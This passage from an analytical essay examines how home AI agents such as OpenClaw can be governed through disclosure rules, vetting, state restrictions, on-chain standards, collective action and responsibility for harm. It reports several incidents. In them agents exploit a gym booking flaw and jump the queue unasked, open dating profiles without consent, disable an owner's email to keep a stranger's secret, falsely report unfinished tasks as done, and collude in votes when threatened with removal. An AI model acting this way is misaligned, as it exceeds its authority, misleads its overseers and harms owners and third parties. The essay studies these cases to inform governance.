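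Using vetting to enforce the disclosure rule raises a deeper problem. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the main test is whether a skill's description, the access it requests and its contents match what users would reasonably expect. A skill called "Haggle in my own voice" might pass, because it does exactly what the person who installs it expects. The test does not include the car seller's expectations. Vetting could be extended to cover them, but only for skills that go through ClawHub, and an operator can write the same instruction in a text file in a minute.

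### Providers and counterparties

A company that runs a model can set terms for all its customers. Anthropic may ban an account for repeated violations of its usage policy. A banned user can appeal through a form, but only after logging in to the banned account, and Anthropic has warned that replies are taking longer than normal. A provider that added a disclosure requirement to its policy could look for violations in the text that passes through its model. But it often wouldn't know whether the recipient was a stranger, and the search would expose a lot of innocent correspondence.

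The people and organizations an agent deals with can refuse it, regardless of which model or harness its operator chose. Matplotlib's maintainers did this when they closed a proposal from the agent MJ Rathbun. A used-car site could likewise require agents to identify themselves and block the accounts of those that don't.

How the site treats honest agents matters just as much. If sellers delete every labelled message, operators who disclose their agents get no replies and soon have a reason to stop disclosing. The site would do better to reward labelling, for example by letting labelled agents contact five sellers a day, and to penalise concealment. It would still struggle to recognise a home agent that sends a single polite email through its owner's account, though it could much more easily notice one that writes to 500 sellers.

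### The state as employer and customer

A government can set conditions for its own offices without regulating anyone else. It might buy only assistants that disclose what they are, and suppliers might then offer the same version to everybody. An institution can also run the software itself. A centre at United Nations University offers OpenClaw in workspaces it built, each with an isolated browser and protection against prompt injection. People who use these workspaces get safeguards that a home user would have to find and switch on.

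China used its power over state bodies in March 2026, for reasons of security rather than disclosure. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources, describes notices to government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks. The notices differed in strictness:

- Some banned certain employees from installing OpenClaw on office computers, and on personal phones that used the company's network.
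- One source said that a ban extended to the families of military personnel.
- Others allowed OpenClaw with prior approval.
- Several told people who had already installed it to inform their superiors, who would check it and possibly remove it.

The industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines around the same time, and the central bank issued a warning about AI in finance, according to *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* (Tom's Hardware).

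Neither report gives the number of removals, so it is unclear how much the notices changed even inside the state. Meanwhile, Tencent and JD.com were releasing OpenClaw apps, and other government agencies, in cities from Shenzhen to Wuxi, were offering start-ups subsidies worth millions of yuan to build on the software. The notices did not cover the exposed installations on Chinese commercial clouds.

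China's notices show that a state can quickly restrict software on machines it controls without identifying any private operators. But they are a poor model of democratic control because they were private, and the two government bodies that Bloomberg asked about them did not immediately reply.

### Threatening a penalty or making the action fail

A law could cover operators who neither work for the state nor sell to it. The EU's AI Act contains a similar disclosure rule, but it puts the duty on the provider of a system that deals directly with people. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes, which leaves out most home operators. The parliament in the example would have to put the duty on home operators explicitly and set a fine.

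A fine leaves the forbidden action possible. The agent sends the unlabelled email, the seller complains, an authority finds the operator, and the operator pays. Hu and Rong use the philosopher John Searle's term "regulative" for rules of this kind, which set out how people should behave. They contrast them with "constitutive" rules, which define what counts as a valid action within a system, so that an action that doesn't meet the definition fails. They compare constitutive rules to a motorway's central barrier, which works whether or not the driver knows the traffic law.

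Their main example is ERC-8183, a draft standard for paid work by agents on the Ethereum blockchain. Suppose that an operator hires somebody else's agent to contact 50 car sellers. The job could proceed as follows:

1. The operator pays the fee into escrow, where a program on the blockchain holds it.
2. The agent writes to the sellers and submits its results.
3. An evaluator checks the work, including whether each first message disclosed that an agent wrote it, and records an attestation if it did.
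4. The program releases the fee only if it finds the attestation. Otherwise the payment fails, and nobody has to trace or punish the agent's owner.

The standard also allows hooks, small programs that add conditions at particular steps. A hook could block the operator from funding the job if the agent's reputation score was too low. That score could come from the registries of ERC-8004, the identity standard for agents.

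In this example, the built-in rule stops the payment but not the emails. By the third step, 50 people may already have received an unlabelled message. The program can't read those messages, so it relies entirely on the evaluator's honesty. If the operator's own agent negotiates, there is no fee to withhold. To block an unlabelled message, somebody would have to enforce the condition in the harness or at the email provider, which the message passes through.

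Hu and Rong accept that ERC-8183 governs only the agents that use it, and that it is neither mature nor widely deployed. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) found that only 2 of the 13 Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI agents were final, though they note that developers often use drafts.

OpenClaw offers a more ordinary example of a built-in rule. A release at the end of March 2026 made plugin installations fail by default if a scan found critical problems or could not finish, though the user could still force the installation with an explicit override. The rule stopped accidents but left the final decision to the owner. That suits a risk that falls mainly on the owner, but it suits disclosure less well because the owner has a reason to override the rule.

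Built-in rules also depend on working code. TechSpot (2026) reports that an Australian man asked his OpenClaw agent to book a morning gym class. The gym's software was supposed to limit how far ahead people could book, but the agent found a flaw that let it reserve places months beyond the limit. It then hacked the system and jumped the queue without being told to. Because the software had failed to stop the agent, the gym needed a person to complain to.

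Another weakness is that a program cannot make exceptions its author did not foresee. Campaigners sometimes test landlords for discrimination by sending matching enquiries under different names. If they used agents for this, disclosure would ruin the test. A court could decide that the campaigners had a good reason not to disclose and waive the fine, but a program that labels every message would label theirs too.

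### Four conditions for power that nobody elected

In ordinary government, a law comes before the physical constraint. A building code, for example, requires fire exits and gets its authority from a legislature. Hu and Rong worry that the technical constraints on decentralised agents may have no such law behind them, so that "the enforcer may persist after the commander disappears". They say built-in rules must meet four conditions: legitimacy, contestability, transparency and non-domination. A harness maintainer or standards body that writes a disclosure rule would have trouble meeting most of them.

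A rule is legitimate only if the people who set it have the proper authority to do so. The OpenClaw Foundation says the software "belongs to the people who use it and help build it". These people may change it and propose improvements, but the Foundation described no vote for them in its launch announcement, and Peter Steinberger still makes the main decisions. Companies have more direct ways to take part. Red Hat is a founding member and employs a core maintainer, and Tencent supplies full-time maintainers for security and ClawHub. The Foundation also convenes a council on agent identity, which would be a natural place to write a disclosure standard, but the car seller has no obvious way to take part in it.

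Standards bodies have the same difficulty. A director at Amazon Web Services chairs the governing board of the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent technology. People in such positions may be well qualified, but the public did not choose them. They would have more legitimacy if they were carrying out a rule that a legislature had already adopted, and kept to its terms.

Contestability means that people can challenge a rule and get it changed. ClawHub partly allows this for skills. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says that any signed-in user can report a listing, that owners can see why ClawHub has hidden theirs, and that banned publishers can appeal. But ClawHub may ban a publisher automatically after a warning, and appeals go to ClawHub itself. For protocols, Hu and Rong suggest upgrade procedures and sunset clauses. For example, a disclosure default could expire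 after two years unless the parliament renewed it. A blockchain program that nobody can alter would not be contestable unless its developers had included such a procedure from the start.

OpenClaw does best on transparency. Anyone can read its code, it has published its scan results for skills, and it discloses in its release notes that the sandbox is off. But Hu and Rong also want an account, in terms ordinary people can understand, of the values and trade-offs in a rule. Few car sellers would finish reading the security notes for version 2.0, which run to hundreds of technical entries.

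Non-domination, a principle from republican political theory, requires that nobody be able to exercise arbitrary power over others through control of the system, even if the people in control currently behave well. OpenClaw reports that one person used to handle all its releases and that two now do, with scripted checks and sign-off. Two people can therefore change the defaults of everyone who accepts updates. The freedom to fork the software limits their power over operators with the skill to do so, but it protects non-experts much less and the people whom agents contact not at all. An outside body that could review the defaults and require the maintainers to justify them would protect those groups better.

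### Whether operators would simply leave

Forks protect operators from overbearing maintainers, but they also let people escape a rule that a public has legitimately adopted. Hu and Rong recognise a similar danger for protocols, because agents can move to blockchains with looser rules. Switching to another harness is easy. TechSpot describes OpenClaw users recommending a self-hosted alternative called Hermes and moving to lighter clones such as zeroclaw and goclaw.

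None of these people is known to have left to escape a rule. TechSpot mentions complaints about stability, as well as competition from ChatGPT Work, Claude Cowork and Microsoft's Scout. Someone who moves to one of those products is again under a single company's control. A fork can also be stricter than the original. NanoClaw, which Hu and Rong list among the forked variants, is billed as a secure harness.

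The usual reply to the objection is that most people keep the defaults. For example, far more employees save into a workplace pension when their employer enrols them automatically. But there is no good count of how many people change their agents' settings. OpenClaw's release notes don't include one, and its usage statistics cover only users who choose to share them.

Two indirect clues suggest, however, that people do change a default that gets in their way. In July, Censys counted more than 54,000 exposed OpenClaw control panels. In each case the owner, or whoever prepared the installation, had chosen to depart from the default. Without a reliable total, we can't say what percentage of installations this is. Many of the users in Zhong and colleagues' reports of file damage had also let their agents act without asking, to avoid constant requests.

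Disclosure wouldn't interrupt anyone, but it might get the owner a worse price. Changing the setting may also be easier than in most software. Version 2.0 of OpenClaw moved much of the configuration out of the initial set-up and invites people to finish it by talking to the agent. If the agent could edit the disclosure setting, an owner would only have to say "stop telling people you're an AI". The maintainers could require a manual change instead, which would keep the default in place for owners who object only mildly.

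Even if nearly everyone kept the default, most messages to strangers might still be unlabelled. In a hypothetical population of a million agents, 900,000 label their messages and contact one stranger each a week. The other 100,000 have the setting switched off and contact 50 each. They send 5 million of the 5.9 million weekly messages, or about 85 per cent. Some imbalance of this kind is likely, because people who use agents for bulk messages have the most to gain from hiding that they do.

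The other reply, that agents need mainstream services, is strongest for those operators. Anyone who contacts 50 strangers a week needs an email account, a phone number or a profile on a busy site, and a fork does not supply these. The services can limit how many new people an account may contact, even if they cannot tell who wrote the messages. A legislature could require large services to enforce such limits, instead of trying to enforce rules against every operator.

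A default and limits on bulk messages would cover most indifferent operators and many who send a lot of messages. They would miss someone who runs a fork and sends a few convincing messages from an ordinary email account. That operator can be penalized only if someone suspects that an agent is involved, and the recipient may never suspect it.

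## Getting many users to act together

Operators may all want a rule and still not follow it. Suppose some agents retry failed requests hundreds of times a minute, and websites respond by blocking every agent they detect. All operators would be better off if everyone limited their agent's requests. But a limit slows an agent down, and no website will lift its block because one operator adopted a limit.

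The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested people in large groups normally won't work towards a common goal unless something forces them to or gives them a separate reward for doing so. This holds even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. Voters may therefore approve a rule that few of them go on to follow.

### What one careful operator gains

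In a hypothetical group of a million operators, a safe set-up costs each one $10 a year in time and slower service. Each set-up prevents $30 of harm that would otherwise fall evenly on the whole group. If everyone adopts it, each operator pays $10 and avoids $30 of harm, for a gain of $20.

An operator who adopts it alone still pays the $10 but receives only a millionth of the $30, or $0.00003. The table shows one operator's yearly gain or loss, to the nearest dollar, compared with nobody adopting it.

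| | Nobody else adopts it | Everyone else adopts it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator adopts it | Loses $10 | Gains $20 |
| The operator does not | No change | Gains $30 |

The operator is about $10 better off without the safe set-up, whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, the group gives up $20 million a year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes this as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and defines a free rider as someone who receives a benefit without contributing to its cost.

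Whether operators adopt the set-up depends heavily on the size of the group. With only two operators, each would get back $15 of the $30 and would adopt it without encouragement. In a group of ten, each would get back only $3, but the others would notice who had not adopted it and could complain. In a very large group, which Olson called "latent", no one notices whether any one member contributes, so no one reacts. This is especially true of home agents, because even a curious neighbour can't see how somebody else's agent is set up.

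### Three ways to change the choice

Olson's solution is a "selective incentive", a reward or penalty that depends on whether a person contributes. For agents it could take at least three forms.

A website could admit only agents with the safe set-up. An operator who values access at $15 a year would be $5 better off adopting the set-up to get it. The website has a reason to impose this condition because the excess requests harm it. But it has to recognise agents that lack the set-up, which is difficult when an agent works through its owner's browser.

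A subsidy of $11 per operator would cost $11 million and prevent $30 million of harm. Some operators would take the money and switch the safeguards off, so someone would also have to check that they stayed on. A voluntary fund would run into the original problem, because each operator would prefer the others to pay into it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom calls this a second-level dilemma in her chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009). Making and enforcing rules benefits everyone in the group, including those who didn't help. A government can avoid this problem by raising the money through taxes.

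An association can attract members by bundling its work for the whole group with a service that only members get. Olson's best example is the American Medical Association. Its lobbying benefited all doctors, including non-members, but members also got help with malpractice suits, which few doctors could do without. An operators' association could likewise offer to repair the damage when a member's agent goes wrong, provided the member uses the safe set-up. Suppose this help is worth $25 a year to a member and costs $8 to provide, and the association charges $10. After also paying $10 for the safe set-up, the member is still $5 better off, and the association has $2 left to maintain its rules.

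A competitor could undercut this association by selling the same help for $8 without the safety condition. The customer would then be $17 better off. Olson recognised that an organisation in a fully competitive market has no surplus to spend on a common cause. The association would need an advantage that its competitor lacks, such as lower repair costs because its members' agents cause less damage.

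A successful bundle also gives the association power over its members. Olson mentions a doctor who founded a cooperative hospital and was expelled from his medical society. He lost his malpractice insurance and the chance to have other doctors testify for him. An association of agent operators could punish an unpopular member in a similar way.

Operators could instead hold a binding vote on whether everyone must contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people can't free ride through such a vote. Each operator in the example would choose between gaining $20 and gaining nothing, so each would vote yes. Somebody would then have to enforce the result, or each operator would again face the original choice of whether to contribute.

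### Why some groups cooperate anyway

People cooperate more than Olson's argument predicts. OpenClaw is free to everyone, yet 933 people contributed to version 2.0. Some probably enjoyed the work or wanted a feature for themselves. Others may have wanted recognition, which is a selective incentive.

Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, describes laboratory experiments that help explain when people cooperate. Eight people repeatedly decided how many tokens to invest in a shared resource that paid less as they overused it. The group would have earned the most by investing 36 tokens in total. Standard theory predicted that self-interested players would invest 64, and players who couldn't communicate invested even more.

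When the participants could talk face to face, they often agreed on a limit and kept to it, although nothing enforced their promises. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines did best, earning 90 per cent of the highest possible return after fines. Ostrom concludes that the pessimistic predictions are roughly right only when people can't communicate and don't know one another's reputations.

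Regular contributors to a software project know each other's names and argue every day, unlike a million home operators, who mostly don't know or talk to each other. Voluntary restraint therefore seems much more likely among people whose agents share a particular place, such as a software project, than among operators in general.

### Problems that more cooperation would not solve

Olson's remedies assume that the members of a group would gain if they all contributed. This isn't true when the harm falls only on outsiders. Suppose the safe set-up costs each operator $10 and prevents $30 of harm to people selling used cars by making agents honest with them. If all million operators adopted it, they would lose $10 million and the sellers would gain $30 million. The operators would have no common interest in doing this, and organising them could make things worse, because their association might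 campaign against a rule requiring it. The pressure to adopt it has to come from a law, from the sellers or from a car site that needs to keep its sellers happy.

Agents can also do damage together even when each behaves acceptably. Suppose a clinic releases its appointments at 8 a.m. and 100,000 agents ask for one in the same second. The clinic's website crashes, even though every request is polite and every agent has the safe set-up. Spreading the requests randomly over an hour would reduce them to about 28 a second. But an operator who wants an appointment would lose out by waiting, so the clinic would do better to collect requests all morning and draw lots. For something that doesn't run out, such as a weather forecast, a random delay does almost no harm and could be a default in the harness.

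Such effects may become more common as agents deal directly with one another. In the talk *AI + Democracy*, Siddarth, the head of the Collective Intelligence Project, expects interactions to increase much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, while a thousand can form almost 500,000. Testing each agent separately would not reveal what happens when they all respond to the same event.

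### Ostrom's principles applied to agents

Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for a long time, some for centuries. She couldn't find specific rules that worked everywhere, but the lasting systems had eight broad features in common. She warned against treating these features as a blueprint. A later review of more than 100 studies found that two-thirds supported the pattern she found.

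The table compares a single software project that receives code from agents with the whole population of home agents.

| Principle | One software project | All home agents |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Mostly achievable, since the project controls what it accepts | Hard, since anyone can start an agent or pass it off as a person |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | Achievable, since each project can set its own limits | Hard for any single rule |
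| A say for most of the people affected | Achievable for contributors, less so for people who only use the software | Hard, since each errand affects different people |
| Monitoring by users or by people who answer to them | Achievable for submitted code, but not for what the agent does elsewhere | Hard, since the records are private |
| Sanctions that start low and increase | Easy, from a correction to a ban | Possible within each service, but a banned operator can go to another |
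| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Achievable through moderators and appeals | Hard between strangers in different countries |
| Official respect for users' right to make rules | Usually met | Usually met for voluntary groups, though they can't bind others |
| Layers of governance that fit together | Achievable, with the project's rules inside those of its hosting site and the law | Only partly met, since services, harness makers and states seldom coordinate |

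Ostrom derived her principles from studying shared resources that people can use up, such as fish. Careless agents instead add something harmful, such as spam or bad code. Zhou and Ianchenko (2026), in *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles*, ask whether the principles also apply to shared harms. They compare the Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, with the international trade in electronic waste.

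They found all eight principles at work in Linux. Nobody can add code to the main version without a maintainer's approval, so the boundary and the monitoring are part of the ordinary work. Sanctions increase gradually. In 53 recent discussions of rejected code, maintainers most often responded by suggesting a fix, which they did 22 times. They may ban people who repeatedly act in bad faith. In 2021, after researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted bugs, the project banned everyone who used one of that university's email addresses.

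The trade in electronic waste has almost the opposite features. The Basel Convention, which has 191 parties, restricts shipments across borders, but exporters can get around the restrictions by describing waste as used goods. In 2013, more than half of the parties failed to report comparable statistics. The Convention classes shipments as legal or illegal but has no enforcement arm of its own.

Home agents are like Linux contributions when they submit work to a project, and like electronic waste when they act elsewhere. An operator can pass an agent off as a person, much as an exporter can pass waste off as used equipment. However, Zhou and Ianchenko compared only two main cases and did not measure how much either system reduced harm. Linux may succeed mainly because all its code has to go through one gate, rather than because of the other principles.

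Ostrom's chapter in Ingram and Hong reports that fishers who could exclude others were better able to keep out intruders and invest in managing their fishery, even without the right to sell it. A forum can likewise exclude agents without owning them, but the world's operators can't exclude a newcomer who downloads OpenClaw.

Agent communities can most easily meet the principles of local rule-making and graduated sanctions. A forum might first send a warning, then cut an agent's limit from ten posts a day to one, and finally ban its operator. This would treat a beginner's mistake differently from a spam campaign. The forum could also try a rule for a month and change it without waiting for a legislature.

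Outside rules can weaken local cooperation if authorities rarely enforce them. Ostrom describes an experiment in Colombia about harvesting a forest. Participants in five villages could discuss how much to take, while those in another five faced an official limit and a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection in each round. Those under the official limit took more. If a law on home agents came with few inspections, it could have the same effect, although villagers who depend on the same forest have far more reason to trust one another than operators do.

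### What happens when nobody owns the software

Blockchain organisations have tested collective decision-making with open membership. People who hold an organisation's digital tokens vote on changes to a shared program or on how to spend common funds, usually with one vote per token. In 2022 the analysis company Chainalysis examined ten large blockchain organisations and found that in several, less than 1 per cent of holders had 90 per cent of the voting power.

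Low turnout makes this concentration matter more. If the holders of only 10 per cent of the tokens vote, a voter with slightly more than 5 per cent can decide the result alone. By Olson's argument, small holders stay away because studying a proposal might take an hour and their few votes will almost never change the outcome.

Xia and colleagues list Steem, a blockchain for social media, among networks with known risks of a takeover. In February 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company that had launched Steem, along with its large holding of tokens. The network's operators, whom token holders had elected, froze those tokens. Sun then won control with the help of cryptocurrency exchanges, which voted with their customers' tokens. Within weeks, many users had moved to Hive, a fork that left out the company's tokens.

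The fork gave Steem's users a way out that shareholders of an ordinary company don't have, but it also split the community. An agent project that let people vote with tokens would run the same risks. Giving each person one vote prevents wealthy people from having more votes than others, but the project then has to check that nobody votes twice, and turnout may still be low.

Federated social networks somewhat resemble home agents in how people run them. On Mastodon, thousands of separate servers exchange posts. Each has its own moderators and rules, and can block any other server. When Gab, a network popular with the far right, adopted a modified copy of Mastodon's software in 2019, nobody could take the software away. Many servers blocked Gab instead, so their users no longer saw its posts. Communities could block a spam-sending fork of OpenClaw in the same way, if they could recognise it.

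Blocking protects each community but doesn't stop what happens on the blocked server. Server operators can share blocklists, which saves work, but a mistake on a popular list spreads to everyone who uses it. Small servers also often lack the staff and tools to find serious abuse on their own pages. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory searched about 325,000 posts from some of the largest servers over two days and found 112 matches with known images of child sexual abuse.

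### Letting an association keep the rules

Few operators want to write permissions, follow security news and vote on every rule, and people pay less attention as they get more requests. An association could do much of this work for them. Volunteers already do something similar for web users by maintaining EasyList, a list of advertising addresses that ad blockers download automatically. A consumer group, for example, could publish a set of rules for agents, such as "never read private messages" and "ask before spending more than $20". Operators would choose the group once and could override individual rules.

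A rule set costs nothing to copy, so most users would probably not pay for it. But a few enthusiasts may be enough to maintain it, as they are for the ad-blocking list EasyList. A bigger worry is that funders could influence the rules. The maker of Adblock Plus, a popular ad blocker, lets some "acceptable" advertisements through by default and charges large companies that take part. An association that took money from shops could similarly let their messages past its members' agents. Members would need to see who funds the association and be able to switch easily to another rule set.

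A cooperative would give its members formal control, usually with one vote each. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes two related arrangements for data. In a data cooperative, modelled on a credit union, members own the organisation that manages and analyses their data. In a data trust, a trustee manages people's data and must act in their interests. A cooperative of agent operators could also rent computing power, test skills and employ someone to handle complaints.

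*AI as commons* (Kostakis and Tympas, 2025) gives a real example of community control over a model. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected 310 hours of speech from 2,500 people in ten days to build an AI model for the Māori language. It trained the model on its own hardware and wrote a licence to stop others from using the data against the community. The contributors already shared a language and a purpose. Users of the same agent software have much less in common, so a cooperative might work better if it grew out of an existing library, trade union or patients' group.

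### Intermediaries with a duty of loyalty

Members can't watch everything an association or company does for them. In some professions, the law addresses this by imposing duties of care and loyalty. A lawyer, for example, may not secretly work for the other side. In *Rise of the Knowmebots*, Whitt (2025) calls for similar duties for providers of personal agents. Without them, an agent may become a "double agent" that appears to work for its user while serving someone else. A travel assistant might recommend a hotel because the assistant's maker receives a commission, and the traveller would have no way to tell.

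Whitt distinguishes an agent's ability to act from its authority to represent its user. Most development effort goes into ability. Evidence of authority could include informed consent, clear instructions and independence from the large platforms. People who run OpenClaw at home can read its code and choose the model, which removes some opportunities for the agent to secretly serve someone else. But most people will not read the code, and a company's model or a skill written by a stranger could still favour one seller over another.

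Reisman and Whitt (2024), in *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy*, make a broader case for loyal agents, arguing that no developer can build one assistant that suits a whole society because people and communities want different things. Each agent should instead serve its own user and negotiate with other agents, so that a balance emerges from many relationships. This requires shared technical standards that let a customer's agent deal with a company's system. They expect businesses to resist, since platforms profit more from agents that serve the platform.

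Siddarth also supports personal agents, because public consultations can reveal what people want but give them no leverage over a company that ignores the answer. An agent could provide some leverage by comparing services, negotiating and helping its user leave. Siddarth says this would require tests of how faithfully agents represent people from different cultures, audits that take little effort, and ways for large numbers of agents to coordinate.

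Loyal agents could also reduce the work of organising, which Olson counted among the main obstacles for large groups. They could find 50,000 customers of the same AI company who object to a new contract term, agree on a demand and prepare to move them all to a competitor. People might join if it took two minutes instead of several evenings.

### Delegates that vote

Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, takes delegation much further by proposing that every citizen have an AI agent that knows their opinions and votes for them on each piece of legislation. Citizens could decide how much freedom to give the agent and step in on particular issues. Lavi sees this as a return to direct democracy, which large societies have found impractical because nobody has time to read every bill. A cooperative of operators could try this on a smaller scale by letting agents vote on changes to its rules.

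Delegates may misstate their owners' views, and shared errors are much more dangerous than random ones. Suppose 48 per cent of a million people support a proposal. If each delegate independently has a 10 per cent chance of voting the wrong way, the errors on the two sides largely cancel out. Support appears to be 48.4 per cent (0.48 × 0.9 + 0.52 × 0.1), and the proposal still fails.

Suppose all the delegates use the same model, which has a slight bias towards the proposal. They record every supporter correctly but record 10 per cent of opponents as supporters. Support then appears to be 53.2 per cent instead of 48 per cent, and the proposal passes. The delegates would have recorded almost 95 per cent of people correctly, so most owners who checked would find nothing wrong. Using several different models would help only if they did not share this bias.

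Delegates might also adapt to the voting rules instead of following their owners' wishes. Kostakis and Tympas describe an informal experiment by the YouTuber PewDiePie, who had several models answer questions and vote for the best answer. He told them he would remove any model that consistently failed to win votes. The models began to support one another even when this produced worse answers, and they stopped when he switched to simpler models. This is only an anecdote, and the models represented nobody, but it is a reason to test delegates under the actual voting rules as well as on their knowledge of their owners.

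Lavi accepts that the proposal depends on solving error and bias. Lavi also discusses manipulation by false stories online, which could influence many delegates at once because they would get much of their information there. On privacy, Lavi replies that people care less about political anonymity than they used to, and would need it less if power were widely distributed. This is unconvincing, because a secret ballot also protects voters from employers, relatives and anyone who wants to buy their vote, and a delegate would hold a detailed file on its owner's politics. Lavi considers power the most serious difficulty, because leaders would have to build a system that takes power away from them.

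Even an accurate delegate can't fully replace a citizen in a decision. People sometimes change their minds when they hear from those a rule would hurt, and a delegate that votes based on its owner's existing opinions removes the chance to do so. It would be safer to let delegates summarise proposals and point out the few that matter to their owner, who would then vote.

### When loyalty makes cooperation harder

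An agent can serve its user faithfully at other people's expense, for example by hiding a car's faults from a buyer or exploiting a seller who is obviously desperate for money. Reisman and Whitt's balance between agents works only if both sides have good ones, and wealthier people may be able to afford better ones. A duty of loyalty therefore needs limits, as it has for lawyers, who may argue for a client but not lie to the court. Whitt discusses a proposal from Google DeepMind that makes these conflicts explicit by considering the user, the assistant, the developer and society together, but somebody must still decide whose interests prevail.

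Loyalty can also make Olson's problem worse. If an operator asks a loyal agent whether to adopt the $10 safe set-up, the agent may correctly answer that the operator would be better off letting others do it. Many people would contribute out of habit or fairness, without calculating whether it benefits them. An agent that always does this calculation for them could make them less willing to contribute.

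Agents could instead help their owners make conditional promises. An operator might agree to adopt the safe set-up only if at least 400,000 others do. Each participant would then pay $10 to avoid about $12 of harm, and nobody would have to fear being the only one to pay. But an operator who stayed out would get the same $12 benefit without paying, and a single refusal would almost never cause the plan to fail. The promise would work best alongside an access condition, with websites lifting their blocks only for agents that had joined.

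## Assigning responsibility and repairing harm

Some agents will hurt people no matter how well operators cooperate. The injured person may want money, a correction or an explanation, but everyone who contributed to the agent's action can blame someone else.

### Many hands, responsibility gaps and crumple zones

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this idea to computing in the 1990s. She added other obstacles to assigning responsibility, such as people blaming the computer and software companies claiming ownership of a program while refusing liability for it.

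In 2004, Andreas Matthias described a different problem, which he called the responsibility gap. A machine that learns may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, and Matthias argued that blaming either of them would then be unfair. Tracing an agent to its operator does not solve this problem, because it can arise even when everyone knows who the operator is.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the system's makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

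In the problem of many hands, there is plenty of responsibility, but it is hard to divide. In a responsibility gap, there is too little because nobody did anything blameworthy. In a crumple zone, too much falls on one person. Fixing one of these problems can cause another. Making operators answer for everything their agents do would close the responsibility gap, but it could put too much responsibility on a beginner who trusted the default settings.

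### The two MoltMatch profiles

Two similar cases from the dating site MoltMatch in February 2026 raise different problems. According to an AFP report in The Star, *Hot bots* (2026), Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student in California, told his OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook, the social network for agents, and other platforms because he wanted to explore what it could do. The agent made him a MoltMatch profile and began screening potential dates. Luo was looking for love, but he had not asked the agent to do this, and he said the profile didn't show who he really was.

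The other profile, "June Wu", had nine matches and was third on the site's "most wanted" list. Its photographs showed June Chong, the Malaysian model, who had no AI agent and did not use dating apps. She told AFP that she felt very vulnerable and wanted the profile removed.

The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the incident, attributes the use of the photographs to OpenClaw. But Andy Chun, a professor of digital innovation whom AFP consulted, thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account containing Chong's pictures. The site only let agents swipe, match, message and tip. If Chun is right, the summary wrongly attributes a person's action to OpenClaw.

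The table lists what each party probably knew and could have done. AFP does not identify the model behind Luo's agent or any skill it used.

| Party | What it knew or could have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Luo | That his instruction was broad, though perhaps not that agents had a dating site | Named the platforms, or required approval for new accounts |
| Whoever set up "June Wu" | That Chong had not consented | Not used her photographs |
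| OpenClaw's makers | That agents could open accounts, but not what this one was doing | Made agents ask by default before opening an account in their owner's name |
| The author of a skill, if the agent used one | What the skill told agents to do | Told agents to ask their owner first |
| The model provider, if it was a company | The text that the agent sent, though probably nobody read it | Trained the model to check before acting on intimate matters |
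| Nectar AI, the company behind the site | That agents were signing up on people's behalf | Asked each owner to confirm, checked photographs and removed profiles after complaints |
| X, if Chun is right | That an account used Chong's pictures, once somebody reported it | Removed the account |

Luo's profile is a case of many hands, since any of several parties could have prevented it by asking him a single question. It is hardly a responsibility gap, because anyone who builds a dating site for agents can foresee that some will sign up without asking. Luo's instruction was careless, but blaming only him would make him a crumple zone. A skill's author would have faced few checks, because OpenClaw's registry had no formal review process at the time, according to the security company Securonix.

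Someone is probably to blame in Chong's case, but nobody has identified that person. She did not need to find them to get what she wanted, because the site could have taken the profile down. AFP asked Nectar AI, the site and X for comment and received no reply.

### What researchers saw in two weeks of testing

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) repeatedly encountered the question of who is at fault. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents fail. The agents ran on rented virtual machines, with their own email accounts and unrestricted command-line access. The study describes eleven cases in which something went wrong.

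In one case described by Shapira and colleagues, someone other than the owner asked an agent to protect a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it disabled its whole email client without properly checking that the secret was gone. (In their discussion of fault, they instead say it deleted the owner's mail server.) They list five candidates for blame: the person who asked, the agent, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers of the harness and the company that trained the model. They don't choose among them, noting that the answer would differ between psychology, philosophy and law.

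Shapira and colleagues also found problems with the usual answer, that the owner is responsible. The agents could not reliably tell their owner from other people, and tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or forceful. Several reported that they had finished a task when they had not, so an owner who relied on these reports would not have known to step in. When one agent's action triggered another's, it was even harder to work out who had caused the result. Shapira and colleagues conclude that responsibility is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs".

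This is too strong as a general conclusion. The researchers were trying to cause failures, so their cases show what can happen but not how often. People also gave most of the high-level directions, and the agents rarely took the initiative even when told to. A court can also hold several of the five candidates responsible for the same harm. The experiment does support blaming the owner less when the settings are hard to understand. The researchers chose the agents' broad permissions, but they note that OpenClaw on a personal machine can by default access all the machine's files, credentials and services.

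### A theorem about responsibility that nobody can bear

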